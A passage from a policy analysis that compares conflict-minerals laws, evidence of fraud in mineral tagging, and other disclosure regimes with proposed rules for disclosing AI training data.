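| Stoop and colleagues | 2010 | 2015 | Weak evidence of less looting | More violence |
| Baik and colleagues | 2014 | 2019 | Less conflict | Weak evidence of more conflict |
| Chang and Christensen | 2010 | 2023 | Not the main subject | No significant change |
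| Rockmore and colleagues | 2010 | 2022 | No consistent effect | More violence |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different start dates. Suppose that the monthly chance of conflict in a tin-mining territory was 10% before the law, 20% during the boycott and 14% after companies began reporting. From the same accurate data, a researcher who starts in 2010 would conclude that the law increased conflict, while one who compares only the last two periods would find a 30% decrease.

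Rockmore and colleagues object that Baik and colleagues have no data from before the law, since buyers and the Congolese government reacted years before the first reports. This is a strong objection to reading the 35% decrease as the law's total effect. Baik and colleagues intended to measure the additional effect of reporting itself. That helps a government decide whether to keep such a rule, but a government deciding whether to introduce one should also count the harm done while companies prepare.

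The later decrease could have other causes too. The M23 rebels captured Goma in 2012 and were defeated a year later, so some areas would have become calmer by 2015 even without any reports. Tagging also spread in those years, partly in response to the law, and allowed more miners to sell officially.

None of the studies that start in 2010 can fully separate the effects of the law from those of Kabila's suspension. Of the 27 treated territories in Stoop and colleagues' study, 22 were under the suspension. The estimates that end in 2012 therefore measure the combined effect of the suspension, the boycott and the law. The suspension lasted only six months and is unlikely to have directly caused violence in 2015, but it may have had lasting effects. Research that Stoop and colleagues cite found that it transferred illicit control of some mines to officers and officials more loyal to Kabila.

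Other changes in the war create similar problems. In 2009 the Congolese and Rwandan armies attacked a rebel group in the Kivus, and violence that year was unusually high in areas with gold. From 2017, alliances between armed groups shifted, and two groups that often attack civilians grew stronger. Rockmore and colleagues' gold result also appears in data that end in 2016, so the changes from 2017 cannot explain all of it.

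Better reporting could have made violence appear to rise. A new local monitoring project was the only source for 6% of the violent events recorded in eastern Congo in 2017 and for 38% in 2018. Rockmore and colleagues removed those events and got a similar result for gold.

Chang and Christensen offer a more serious challenge, which weakens but does not overturn the case that the law caused more violence around gold. They compared towns and villages that have gold-bearing rock within 10 kilometres with others in the same territory, and found no significant change in conflict around 2010. Comparing neighbouring places greatly reduces the risk of blaming the law for a war that was already worse in the Kivus. But if armed groups leave a mine and loot villages across the territory, both kinds of place become more violent, and the comparison would not detect the increase.

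Whether a study compares Congo with neighbouring countries explains less of the difference in results than the start date does. Bloem compared Congo with countries outside the law and found a large increase in violence, and most studies within eastern Congo also found increases. Baik and colleagues found a decrease in the covered countries' mining areas relative to other parts of Africa, and also in the 3T areas of eastern Congo. However, comparing 3T areas with gold areas can make the law look better than it was. If five battles move from tin territories to gold territories, the gap between the two changes by ten in the tin territories' favour, but the total number of battles is unchanged.

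Some of the early harm appears to have faded. Stoop and colleagues found that the increases in looting and attacks on civilians in an average treated territory were no longer significant when they added data from 2013 to 2015. But Rockmore and colleagues estimate that the increase around gold mines lasted until at least 2022. Bloem found essentially no change in conflict after a 2017 SEC staff statement relaxed enforcement of the rule, perhaps because many companies kept following it.

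There is good evidence that the law and the boycott did not make eastern Congo safer, and fairly good evidence that they shifted violence towards gold mines. The evidence that conflict later fell around 3T mines is weaker but should not be dismissed.

### Displacement in AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that pressure moves activity to areas the rules cover poorly. A developer facing complaints about scraping news sites could buy copies of the same articles from a private data broker. Under the EU template, it would have to name that dataset only if the dataset's existence were already public. In California, a developer could train on text generated by another model that had learned from the articles, and report that it used synthetic data without naming that model. In both cases, the disclosure would look cleaner, but the journalists' work would still shape the developer's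 model.

Anyone judging an AI disclosure law should therefore look at all the data developers use, including categories they can describe vaguely. A fall in reported scraping could be misleading in the same way as the fall in conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine, which looked like success until researchers checked farther away.

Measuring the law's effect would also be harder in AI. Developers often train a single model for customers everywhere, so a European or Californian rule may change the models sold in every other market. Researchers would then have few models unaffected by the rule for comparison.

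The harm to miners and their children has no close equivalent in AI. Few authors depend on income from AI training, so most would not lose their livelihood if a developer dropped their work from a dataset. Data workers, who label examples and rate models' answers for pay, are the most exposed. Some could lose work if developers replaced human labelling with synthetic data to avoid questions about how they obtained the labels. But there are far fewer data workers than people who relied on artisanal mining in Congo, by one estimate up to 16% of the country's population.

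## Investigations of false tags and certificates

Much of the evidence that the mines improved depends on mineral tags and conflict-free certificates. Investigators have since found people attaching tags to ore from other mines, including mines that armed groups controlled.

### How a sack of ore gets its tag

ITSCI, the tin industry's tagging scheme, covers tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from Congo, Rwanda and Burundi. A sack normally passes through five stages:

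1. ITSCI estimates how much ore a mine can produce and hands out numbered tags to match. In Congo it gives them to SAEMAPE, the state agency that supervises artisanal mining. In Rwanda, state agents get a new supply every two weeks.
2. Miners declare their ore to the agent, who seals each sack with a tag and records the number.
3. A trader takes the sacks to a trading post or processing plant, where workers open them to clean and sort the ore. An agent seals the new sacks with a second set of tags and records which mine tags they replace.
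4. An exporter combines the sacks into a shipment, and the database links their tags to a shipping number.
5. The smelter receives the tag records with the ore, then melts it.

IoT ONE's *Implementing Traceability in the Tin, Tungsten and Tantalum Supply Chain with IoT*, a case study of ITSCI's software, claims that users can find out where any bag was mined, processed, traded and smelted. But ITSCI says that companies cannot get mine-by-mine disclosure for smelted metal, according to Metalnomist's *OEM upstream traceability in 3T supply chains faces a new conflict test* (2025).

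Tags gave officials information they had never had. In ITSCI's *Good news from the end of the African tin supply chain* (2011), the head of the state mining agency's office in Manono, Katanga, recalls setting up observation posts at night to catch smugglers. Once miners needed tags to sell their ore, they came to the office every day to declare what they had dug.

The mineral trade funds ITSCI through membership fees and a levy on the ore that exporters ship, so the scheme's income rises with the tonnage it tags. ITSCI says that it runs at cost and carries any surplus into the following year.

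Untagged ore can enter the tagged supply wherever someone has both a spare tag and an open sack. An agent at a mine with little activity can sell leftover tags or use them on ore that a trader has brought from elsewhere. Workers at a trading post can mix in other ore before the agent seals the new sacks, and an exporter can do the same in its own warehouse.

ITSCI began tagging in the area around Rubaya in 2014 and, in an article on the area, acknowledges allegations that people misused and sold tags. It responded by storing the tags in a box with three padlocks, controlled by SAEMAPE, the miners' cooperatives and the owner of the mining concession. ITSCI (2022) later reported extending such boxes across Congo. A lockbox makes it hard for one person to steal tags, but it does much less to prevent misuse if everyone with a key earns more when more ore leaves with a tag.

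### "The ITSCI Laundromat"

In April 2022 the advocacy group Global Witness published "The ITSCI Laundromat", which accused the scheme of laundering minerals. Its researchers conducted about 90 interviews and compared the tonnage tagged at trading posts with the output of nearby "green" mines, which official inspectors had validated as free of armed groups and child labour.

The best-known result concerns Nzibira, a trading centre in South Kivu. Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence* reports that up to 90% of the minerals that entered the scheme there in the first quarter of 2021 did not come from validated mines. Global Witness said a significant portion of these minerals were linked to conflict and human rights abuses, and that it had documented similar problems at ten other locations. It named three likely sources of the unvalidated ore at Nzibira: Lukoma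 and the mines around Luyuyu, which it linked to armed groups, and a mine called Chigubi, which it linked to child labour.

ITSCI (2022) replied that Global Witness had compared the wrong mines, counting only the seven or so with green status when about 25 mines in the scheme supplied Nzibira. It added that all the official validations had expired. It thought ore from Chigubi was very unlikely to reach Nzibira and said that smugglers from Lukoma probably used other routes. Luyuyu's mines had joined the scheme after the Congolese army improved security there.

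This is a good objection to the 90% figure. Suppose that agents at Nzibira tagged 100 tonnes and that the seven green mines produced 10 of them. The other 90 could all have come from the 18 remaining mines in the scheme, some of which may have been peaceful but never inspected, or they could have come from Lukoma. The comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so 90% is an estimate of how much ore lacked an official inspection, not how much was fraudulent.

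ITSCI could settle the matter by publishing each mine's output, but it refuses. ITSCI (2026) argues that the OECD's guidance on mineral supply chains protects such commercially confidential information. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the output, and ITSCI can dismiss their estimates.

ITSCI's own records show that tagging problems were common. In 2021 it logged 1,325 incidents across about 2,500 sites. Of these, 876 concerned the chain of custody, such as misused tags or implausible tonnages. Another 120 involved rebel groups and militias, though ITSCI judged that only 14 of those had a direct impact on the mineral trade. It also says it has documented agents tagging ore of unknown origin in areas that Global Witness paid less attention to. ITSCI presents the incidents as proof that its monitoring works, with 120 local field staff looking for such problems. That is partly fair, but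 companies further down the supply chain were using the same tags as evidence of where their metal came from.

In October 2024, ITSCI (2024) published its answers to a further Global Witness inquiry, which alleged that tungsten ore from Lukoma had entered the scheme at Nzibira in 2023 and gone on to Europe. A year later, M23 rebels had captured Nzibira, so the question of which nearby mines were peaceful mattered much less.

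### Rubaya's ore and Rwanda's tags

After its defeat in 2013, M23 returned to war in late 2021 with support from the Rwandan army. In April 2024 it seized Rubaya, whose mines of coltan (tantalum ore) produce about 15% of the world's tantalum.

ITSCI suspended its work in areas under M23's control, so Rubaya's ore could no longer get Congolese tags and traders took it to Rwanda. The rebels set up a "mining ministry" to oversee the trade and collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes on it, according to a UN report quoted by allAfrica. UN experts estimated the flow at about 120 tonnes a month, a figure the Panzi Foundation repeats in its *Statement following the publication of the 27 December 2024 letter*.

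These two estimates imply a tax of about $6.67 a kilogram. Global Witness later found that traders paid M23 $4 a kilogram and paid the Rwandan government another $3. Either M23 also charged the miners or one of the estimates is wrong.

Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) reports that, according to UN experts, at least 150 tonnes of coltan crossed fraudulently into Rwanda in 2024 and mixed with Rwandan production. The experts called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chain on record. The trade then grew, and their next report, in July 2025, counted 195 tonnes of minerals crossing in the last week of March alone, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. The UN report named Boss Mining, a Rwandan exporter, as one of the buyers. The company had earlier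 told Reuters that it had never bought coltan from Rubaya. *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says* quotes the same UN report as saying that mixing in Rwanda was "effectively laundering" the minerals.

By late 2025 M23 controlled nearly half of South Kivu's tin and coltan production and over two-thirds of its tungsten, according to the UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025). The experts' latest full report, dated June 5, 2026, says that M23 now runs a parallel administration and that peace agreements have had "limited results", according to allAfrica's *Analyse du nouveau rapport des experts de l'ONU sur la situation* (2026).

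The June report also notes that Rwanda's exports of tin ore rose by 58% in 2025. In its response, ITSCI published figures to show that the growth was in ore it had not tagged.

| Rwanda's exports | Tagged by ITSCI in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Change in official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 3,326 tonnes | -6% | +58% |
| Tantalum | 2,038 tonnes | -13% | +9% |
| Tungsten | About 1,280 tonnes | -18% | +10% |
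| All three | 6,646 tonnes | -11% | +33% |

ITSCI now tags only about half of Rwanda's official exports of these minerals. Competing schemes and companies' own systems cover other exports, and some of the growth in official tin exports may be metal from a Rwandan smelter outside ITSCI. The figures make it unlikely that ITSCI tagged most of the extra exports. They do not show that the ore it tagged was Rwandan, because smuggled ore could have replaced local ore without changing the total.

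Global Witness made that accusation in June 2026. One coltan trader told its investigators that the exporting company in Kigali tags ore from Masisi, the territory around Rubaya, and "thus it becomes Rwandan coltan", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple, Microsoft, Sony and others linked to conflict coltan*. bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* reports that Global Witness also used customs data to work out which companies bought Rwanda's exports, and estimated that smugglers had moved at least 1,400 tonnes within a year of M23's takeover.

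ITSCI correctly objected that the investigation did not tie any specific shipment to conflict financing, and that Rwanda has its own coltan mines. But tags are meant to let buyers tell one shipment from another, and if someone can tag ore after it has crossed the border, neither ITSCI nor its critics can use the tags to tell shipments apart.

### What happened to ITSCI and to Apple

Investigations weakened ITSCI's standing. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body that runs the main audit programme for smelters, used to accept ITSCI's work as part of the checks that smelters must make on ore from risky areas. According to its *RMI Upstream Mechanism Recognition Update*, the RMI had removed ITSCI from its approved list by October 31, 2022, six months after "The ITSCI Laundromat" was published. Bizcommunity's *Responsible Minerals Initiative cuts ITSCI from approved traceability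 list* reports that smelters could still buy ITSCI-tagged ore but would have to do additional due diligence to pass their audits.

In December 2023, ITSCI paused its application to regain recognition from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). In July 2024 the RMI said that it would not consider the application for at least another year. *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence* lists the evidence the RMI reviewed, including the UN experts' findings and other independent reporting. ITSCI (2024) answered that an independent assessor had rated it fully aligned with the OECD's guidance, and that the OECD's method does not require field visits to every country where a scheme operates. This is a weak defence because it does not address the findings of people who had visited.

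ITSCI left the International Tin Association in May 2026 and became an independent non-profit. It says the RMI is ending its recognition of all tagging schemes, which would leave each smelter to judge how far to trust a tag. ITSCI has suspended six Rwandan exporters for failing to show adequate due diligence. But Global Witness found that at least three exporters ITSCI suspended moved to another scheme, and ITSCI repeats this in its reply.

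The companies at the end of the supply chain have faced few legal consequences so far. In December 2024 Congo filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium. Congo accuses Apple of covering up war crimes, laundering tainted minerals, handling stolen goods and deceiving consumers, according to Peters and Peters' *Democratic Republic of Congo pursues criminal complaints against European Apple subsidiaries*. Apple strongly disputed the allegations and said it had told suppliers not to use these minerals from Congo or Rwanda.

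Paris prosecutors closed the French case on February 18, 2025, finding the allegations "not sufficiently well-founded", as *Paris prosecutor drops case against Apple over Congo minerals* reports. The Belgian investigation was still open that November, when the campaign group International Rights Advocates filed a new suit against Apple in the United States, according to Al Jazeera's *US group sues Apple over DR Congo conflict minerals* (2025).

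The French decision shows how hard it is to build a case against a particular buyer over fraud at the mine, since nobody can trace a phone's tantalum back through the smelter. It does not establish that Apple's metal was clean. Apple's instruction to its suppliers repeats the 2011 boycott on a smaller scale, and miners at honestly tagged sites also lose a customer.

### Why false tags pay

People forge labels when labels are valuable. Untagged tin ore sold for $2 a kilogram near Bisie in 2012, and tagged ore could fetch $5 a kilogram at Nyabibwe a year later. At those prices, a 50-kilogram sack would be worth $100 without a tag and $250 with one, so the tag would add $150, more than the ore would be worth without it. The premium changes with the market and can disappear, as it did at Nyabibwe. But the coltan traders who paid $7 a kilogram in levies to get Rubaya's ore into Rwanda evidently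 placed a high value on the prospect of a legal sale.

Tagging schemes get funding from the companies they check. Global Witness accused ITSCI of having a profit motive to tag large volumes, which ITSCI denies. But even a scheme that makes no profit must pay its field staff, and it loses income whenever it suspends an exporter. Competition between schemes makes this worse, because an exporter that can choose its checker has a reason to choose a lenient one. ITSCI says it has heard that other schemes' tags may be available in Rwanda in unlimited amounts, though it has an interest in saying so.

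The simplest test for false tags is to compare a mine's tagged output with what it could plausibly produce. If 20 people with hand tools are supposed to have dug 50 tonnes in a month, some of the ore probably came from elsewhere. ITSCI makes such comparisons, and in 2025 it reported 184 incidents of implausible output or tag misuse in Rwanda, 44 of them high-risk. Buyers and journalists cannot repeat the test without the production figures. Instituto Escolhas' *From Mine to Market*, a set of recommendations by anti-corruption experts, supports such checks and warns that false information can compromise an entire traceability system.

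Audits add little protection because they take place mainly at smelters. An auditor there can confirm that every sack arrived with a valid tag and that the numbers match the shipping papers. Ore from Rubaya can pass both checks if an exporter in Kigali tagged it. The RMI's standard for tin and tantalum smelters carries a disclaimer that the audit does not determine whether the material is conflict-free. The European Commission nevertheless recognised the RMI's programme in October 2025 as equivalent to the due diligence its minerals regulation requires.

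### How much fraud there is

The investigations are strong evidence that people launder ore through tagging schemes and of how they do it. Traders described the method, UN experts tracked the ore across the border, and ITSCI's own incident reports record misuse. This evidence does not establish the overall rate of fraud. Investigators go where they suspect a problem, so findings from Nzibira and Rubaya cannot be generalized to 2,500 other sites. Incident counts depend on how hard ITSCI's staff look, so a rise could mean more fraud or better monitoring.

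Trade data allow a rough estimate of how much smuggled coltan carried ITSCI's tags in Rwanda. Other countries recorded imports of 3,264 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2025. If 120 tonnes a month had continued to arrive from Rubaya, that would be 1,440 tonnes, or 44% of the total. Only 1,226 tonnes left Rwanda outside ITSCI's system, so at least 214 tonnes of the smuggled ore would have carried its tags. But if the true flow was 100 tonnes a month, all of it could have left outside the system. The UN estimate is not precise enough to rule out either case, and traders may also have kept some ore in storage.

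### The same conditions in AI

Nobody has found false provenance claims in AI on a scale close to that of the Rubaya trade. But most of the conditions that made false tags profitable there also exist in AI, and some are stronger.

A developer can write its own model card without anyone else having to approve it. A claim to have used only licensed data is not yet worth much in most markets, which may be the best protection against fraud at present. If large customers start to demand licensed data, or courts start to award damages for using unlicensed data, developers will have more to gain from making the claim falsely. Users have already caught a few developers presenting someone else's base model as their own.

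Certifiers of AI training data could face the same conflict of interest as ITSCI. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers had permission to use their training data, charges those developers a fee and relies heavily on the information they submit. Its certificates may still be accurate, but this arrangement means a rival could attract customers by asking fewer questions.

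Plausibility checks would work well in AI if outsiders had the figures. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of data. Suppose a start-up says it trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. That would take about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 59,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. If the company had only eight such chips for a month, it had 5,760 chip-hours, about a tenth of what it needed, and probably started from another developer's model. But the EU's training-data summary gives the amount of text only as a broad band, and the band that includes 2 trillion tokens starts at 1 billion. Training the same model on 1 billion tokens would take only about 30 hours on one chip.

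An audit limited to the base-model developer could miss a false origin earlier in the supply chain, as a smelter audit can. The developer may show that it downloaded a dataset with a permissive licence attached, and its paperwork would be in order even if the uploader had copied the contents from a pirate library. The AI Office's check of the template is narrower than such an audit.

Training data is easier to audit than tin in one respect. Smelting destroys the evidence of where ore came from, but a developer can keep its training files after it has trained a model. An auditor with access to those files could search them for a particular novel years later, and a law that made developers keep them would preserve that evidence. Researchers are also developing tests that need only the finished model to detect false claims about its ancestry.

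## Comparisons with other laws: what audits, sanctions and import bans add

Mineral tags were unreliable partly because the scheme that issued them earned more when it tagged more ore. American mine inspectors work for the federal government, and since 2010 mining companies have had to tell investors what the inspectors find. This requirement seems to have made mines safer, even though the findings were already on a government website.

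### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The website belongs to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year. It lists each mine's injuries and citations (formal findings that the mine broke a safety rule). Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies that file with the SEC to repeat their mines' records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a separate notice if MSHA issues an imminent danger order, which is used for a particularly serious breach.

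Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. MSHA published the records of both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of also putting them in financial reports. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, where most of the researchers worked, puts the effect at about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries, with a 0.9% fall in labour productivity.

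Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a lower count could mean that they hid more injuries. But citations, which inspectors issue, also fell. The loss of productivity also suggests that companies took precautions.

Investors could already look up the same facts for free, but many may not have known about MSHA's website or may have found its data hard to interpret. Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a company reported an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly. The typical share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse if the company had filed a notice, an extra loss of $28 million for a company worth $2 billion.

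The OECD's *Enhancing Resilience Through Traceability* offers weaker support for this explanation. People in Indonesian government, industry and civil society told its researchers that smelters with a publicly listed partner engaged more with local people than closely held smelters did.

An explosion in April 2010 complicates the mine-safety result. It killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine that belonged to a listed company. Other listed owners may have improved safety because of the attention it drew. Comparing them with unlisted owners removes only the part of that reaction that both groups shared.

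The mine-safety rule is only partly evidence of what disclosure does alone. It gave investors a role, but inspectors had already verified the facts, and MSHA could already fine a mine or order miners out of it. Companies reporting under Section 1502 use the same filing system but mostly repeat what suppliers tell them. A phone maker also has little control over a mine in Congo, whereas a mining company can make its own mine safer. Like the mining company, a base-model developer controls what it reports on, in this case its training data, but no inspector has recorded what that data contains.

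### Food labels and slavery statements

Nutrition labels reach shoppers in a standard form while they are choosing what to buy, but checking the labels is the weak point, as Shen and colleagues show. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture share responsibility for food labels but use different review processes and different definitions of what a label may claim. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. Together, the three agencies oversee hundreds of thousands of claims on products.

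Federal law lets competitors, but not shoppers, sue over a false label. Shen and colleagues give the example of the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola for overstating the pomegranate content of one of its drinks. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later, although Shen and colleagues describe the suit as successful. During the same period, the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over health claims for its own juice.

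Competitors might also help police claims about AI training data, because they know how developers build datasets. But a developer that had itself used pirated books would be reluctant to start a lawsuit in which both sides might have to disclose their records.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act is a better test of disclosure without checks. Since 2015, section 54 has required businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains. The Act suggests topics, but companies can lawfully cover none of them. The only sanction is a court order, which the government has never sought. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre assessed more than 16,000 statements over five years and found that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply.

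Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* (2021) considers separately whether companies comply, whether they change their conduct, and whether there is less slavery. Its researchers found limited compliance. Companies' statements had become longer and more sophisticated, but there was no evidence that companies were doing more. The researchers could not determine whether there was less slavery, because the statements contained too little verifiable information.

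The government had left monitoring to charities that could not afford to do it continuously. The researchers also warn that a long, detailed statement can suggest good practice and so deflect scrutiny. The length of a training-data summary would be an equally poor measure of whether its developer had become more careful.

A bill introduced in June 2026 would strengthen the duty. According to the law firm WFW, a committee of MPs was due to report on it by November 3. *Modern Slavery Act*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that companies would have to cover six topics, including due diligence and training. A company that does nothing on a topic would have to say so and explain why, making omissions much easier to notice. The maximum fine would be 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher. A director would also have to declare that the statement is accurate to the best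 of their knowledge. That would make lying riskier, but someone would still have to find out what was happening in the supply chain to detect it.

### Europe's conflict-minerals regulation

The EU imposes a stronger duty than the US does for the same four minerals. Since January 2021, large importers of these ores and metals have had to look for links to armed groups and serious abuses, act on what they find, and report publicly. The regulation also calls for independent audits. National authorities do their own checks, and each member state sets its own sanctions.

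The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) found no effect in producing countries directly attributable to the regulation. Researchers visited Congo and Colombia and studied nine other countries mainly remotely. People in Congo's mineral trade often knew about the OECD's guidance and the Dodd-Frank Act, but few had heard of the EU regulation. The research ended in the first half of 2023, only two and a half years after the duties began, so it could have missed slower effects.

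European importers had little leverage over Congo's mines. In 2022 the EU bought 7% of Congo's recorded tantalum exports, 3% of its tungsten and almost none of its tin or gold. By value, only about 3.5% of the EU's imports of the four minerals in 2023 came directly from countries with areas listed as conflict-affected and high-risk. More may have arrived indirectly, since IPIS notes that most European importers buy from smelters outside the EU, which often do not fully disclose where their ore came from.

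The audits did not solve that problem. Many importers belonged to industry schemes that audit smelters, but in most official checks on such importers, the importer could not name the minerals' country of origin, which the regulation requires. Enforcement was also uneven. Of the 22 member states that reported to the Commission in 2023, 12 had started or planned checks. The Responsible Minerals Initiative submitted its audit standards for recognition in June 2019, according to the law firm Linklaters, and the Commission took more than six years to approve them.

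The regulation is better designed in that its volume thresholds exempt 94% of importers but are meant to leave at least 95% of the imported volume covered. In 2022, 477 of 8,286 companies had a duty under it. An audit costs €8,000 to €10,000, which is still a lot for a small firm. An AI law could similarly cover most use of AI by regulating a few base-model developers. But volume is a poor guide to risk, because even a small shipment of gold can be worth a great deal to an armed group. Similarly, a small collection of pirated books can be more useful to a developer than a much larger number of web pages.

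### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

Since June 2022 the United States has presumed that all goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, involve forced labour. The Chinese government runs coercive work programmes there for Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. Importers can bring the goods in only if they prove that no forced labour was involved. The same rule applies to goods from companies on an official list, which had 144 names by 2025. Customs officers must therefore count missing proof against the importer, as buyers in the unravelling theory count a seller's silence against the seller.

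CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reports that by August 2025 officers had detained 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion. They have three laboratories that can trace cotton and other materials to their origin by measuring isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions differ from place to place. Importers responded to the detentions, and after officers began stopping vinyl flooring in March 2023, imports of it fell by 48% in a year.

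Tomato paste provides an informal comparison between markets. The BBC tested paste sold as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in some packages from British and European shops, but in none from American shops.

CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants more enforcement, calls the law's impact "enormous", but some of its evidence is less clear. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8%. But its capacity could still have grown. If world capacity doubled from 100 units to 200, Xinjiang's would have risen from 41 to about 50.

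Exporters also sent goods elsewhere. The largest Chinese solar panel makers set up separate production lines for the American market, with polysilicon from outside China. In a 2023 KPMG survey, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped under the law said they had re-exported it to another country.

Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck, in *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain*, found that after an American ban on Xinjiang cotton, direct Chinese exports of cotton and cotton products to the United States fell by 19% where trade continued, and some trade stopped altogether. But American imports from other countries fell only slightly more where factories relied heavily on Chinese cotton, so Xinjiang cotton may still reach American shops in clothes sewn in a third country. Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains*, also found that direct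 imports from Xinjiang had fallen, and expect deeper ties to the region to be hard to remove.

There is little evidence on the people the law is meant to help, because researchers cannot interview Uyghurs in Xinjiang freely. Chinese government reports suggest that state agencies carried out more than 3 million labour transfers in 2023, significantly more than in 2022. CSIS argues that nobody calls a law against murder a failure because murders still happen. That is a fair defence of the law as a way to keep goods made with forced labour out of American shops, but blocking those goods does not by itself mean that fewer people are forced to work.

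The effect on companies also depends on continued enforcement. Officers stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. The value of detained metal shipments has fallen from a peak of $18 million to almost nothing. The OECD could not tell whether this was because importers were tracing their metal better, avoiding risky suppliers or facing fewer checks.

A developer could copy the solar companies by training one model for strict markets on licensed data and another for the remaining markets on all the data it can get. Training two large models is expensive, so few developers would do this unless the strict markets were valuable.

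### The laws side by side

| Law | Audience | Verification | Penalty | Alternatives | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety filings | Investors | Federal inspectors | Lower share price, fines | Other shares | Injuries down 13% |
| US nutrition labels | Shoppers | Little official testing | Rarely imposed | Many other foods | Some healthier products, many wrong labels |
| UK slavery statements | Consumers, charities | None required | Never used | Often unclear | Longer statements, no evidence of more action |
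| Section 1502 | Investors, customers | Mainly smelter audits | Weak since 2017 | Ore from elsewhere | Buyers left Congo; effect on violence disputed |
| EU minerals regulation | National authorities, customers | Audits, uneven official checks | Varies by country | Ore from elsewhere | None traced to the law in producing countries |
| Uyghur forced-labour law | Customs officers | Documents, isotope tests | Loss of the American sale | Goods from elsewhere | Fewer direct imports, some diversion |

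Companies changed their conduct most clearly under the mine-safety rule and the Uyghur law, and in both cases officials could check the facts. But six laws are too few to isolate the effect of these checks, since five features that a law either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. The mine-safety rule differs from the British one in its audience, its checks, its penalties and the control companies have over the problem, so any of these could explain the better result.

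The effects are not comparable either, because researchers measured injuries in one case, trade in another and the quality of statements in a third. The European regulation is a reason not to rely on checks alone, since it has both audits and official inspections on paper.

### Designs for AI

One proposal would have developers give a regulator full details of their training data in confidence. This would protect trade secrets and avoid handing evidence to people who might sue. The EU already has part of such a system. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including information about the origin of their data, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Most providers of open models are exempt.

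The mine-safety result is a reason to make some information public as well as reporting it to a regulator. MSHA already had every record and could punish mine owners, yet conduct improved further once investors were paying attention. A regulator could keep the detailed records confidential and publish its own findings about them. It could also hold a searchable index and tell the blogger from the earlier example whether her site was in the training data, without publishing the whole list. Shen and colleagues warn that government agencies have few AI experts. They recommend that a law name one agency to enforce it, fund that agency properly, and set penalties in proportion to the scale of the violation, none of which AB 2013 does.

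Independent audits of base-model developers would supply some of the missing expertise. An auditor with access to training logs could compare what the developer used with what it declared. If the logs showed 15 trillion distinct tokens and the declared datasets contained 12 trillion, the developer would have to explain the other 3 trillion. The auditor would need to be able to report such a gap without losing the client, which proved difficult in tagging schemes in central Africa. An agency could help by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee.

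Governments have started to require or negotiate audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Both arrangements concern safety, and neither appears to require an auditor to check where training data came from.

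Audits would find more if developers also had a reason to be candid. After the United States added a Chinese parts maker to the Uyghur law's list, a German carmaker told American customs officers that cars bound for US ports contained that supplier's parts. The officers let the carmaker hold the cars in port and replace the parts. Congress later reported that other carmakers appeared not to have come forward.

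A developer cannot swap a dataset out of a finished model so easily, so the law would probably have to protect developers that disclose by lowering the damages they owe. In the earlier example, disclosure raised the chance of losing a $3,000 claim from 20% to 30%, which raised the expected cost from $600 to $900. If the law cut damages by a third for developers that disclosed everything, the expected cost would be 30% of $2,000, or $600 again. The developer would lose nothing by disclosing, and authors would receive the same amount on average.

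But the developer would also lose its new reason to buy licences that cost between $600 and $900. Lawmakers could avoid this by offering the discount only for models trained before a certain date. Authors might still object to a smaller payment for works that developers had already taken.

Under a due-diligence duty, by contrast, a developer would have to check a dataset's licences and origins before training, investigate warning signs such as an anonymous uploader, and leave the dataset out if it could not resolve them. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act contains a narrow version of this duty, requiring providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In its report, the OECD concludes that tracing minerals from end to end is often neither feasible nor desirable, and advises governments to reserve the most demanding methods for the most sensitive materials. For AI, that would mean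 close checks on book collections and medical records, and lighter ones on government publications.

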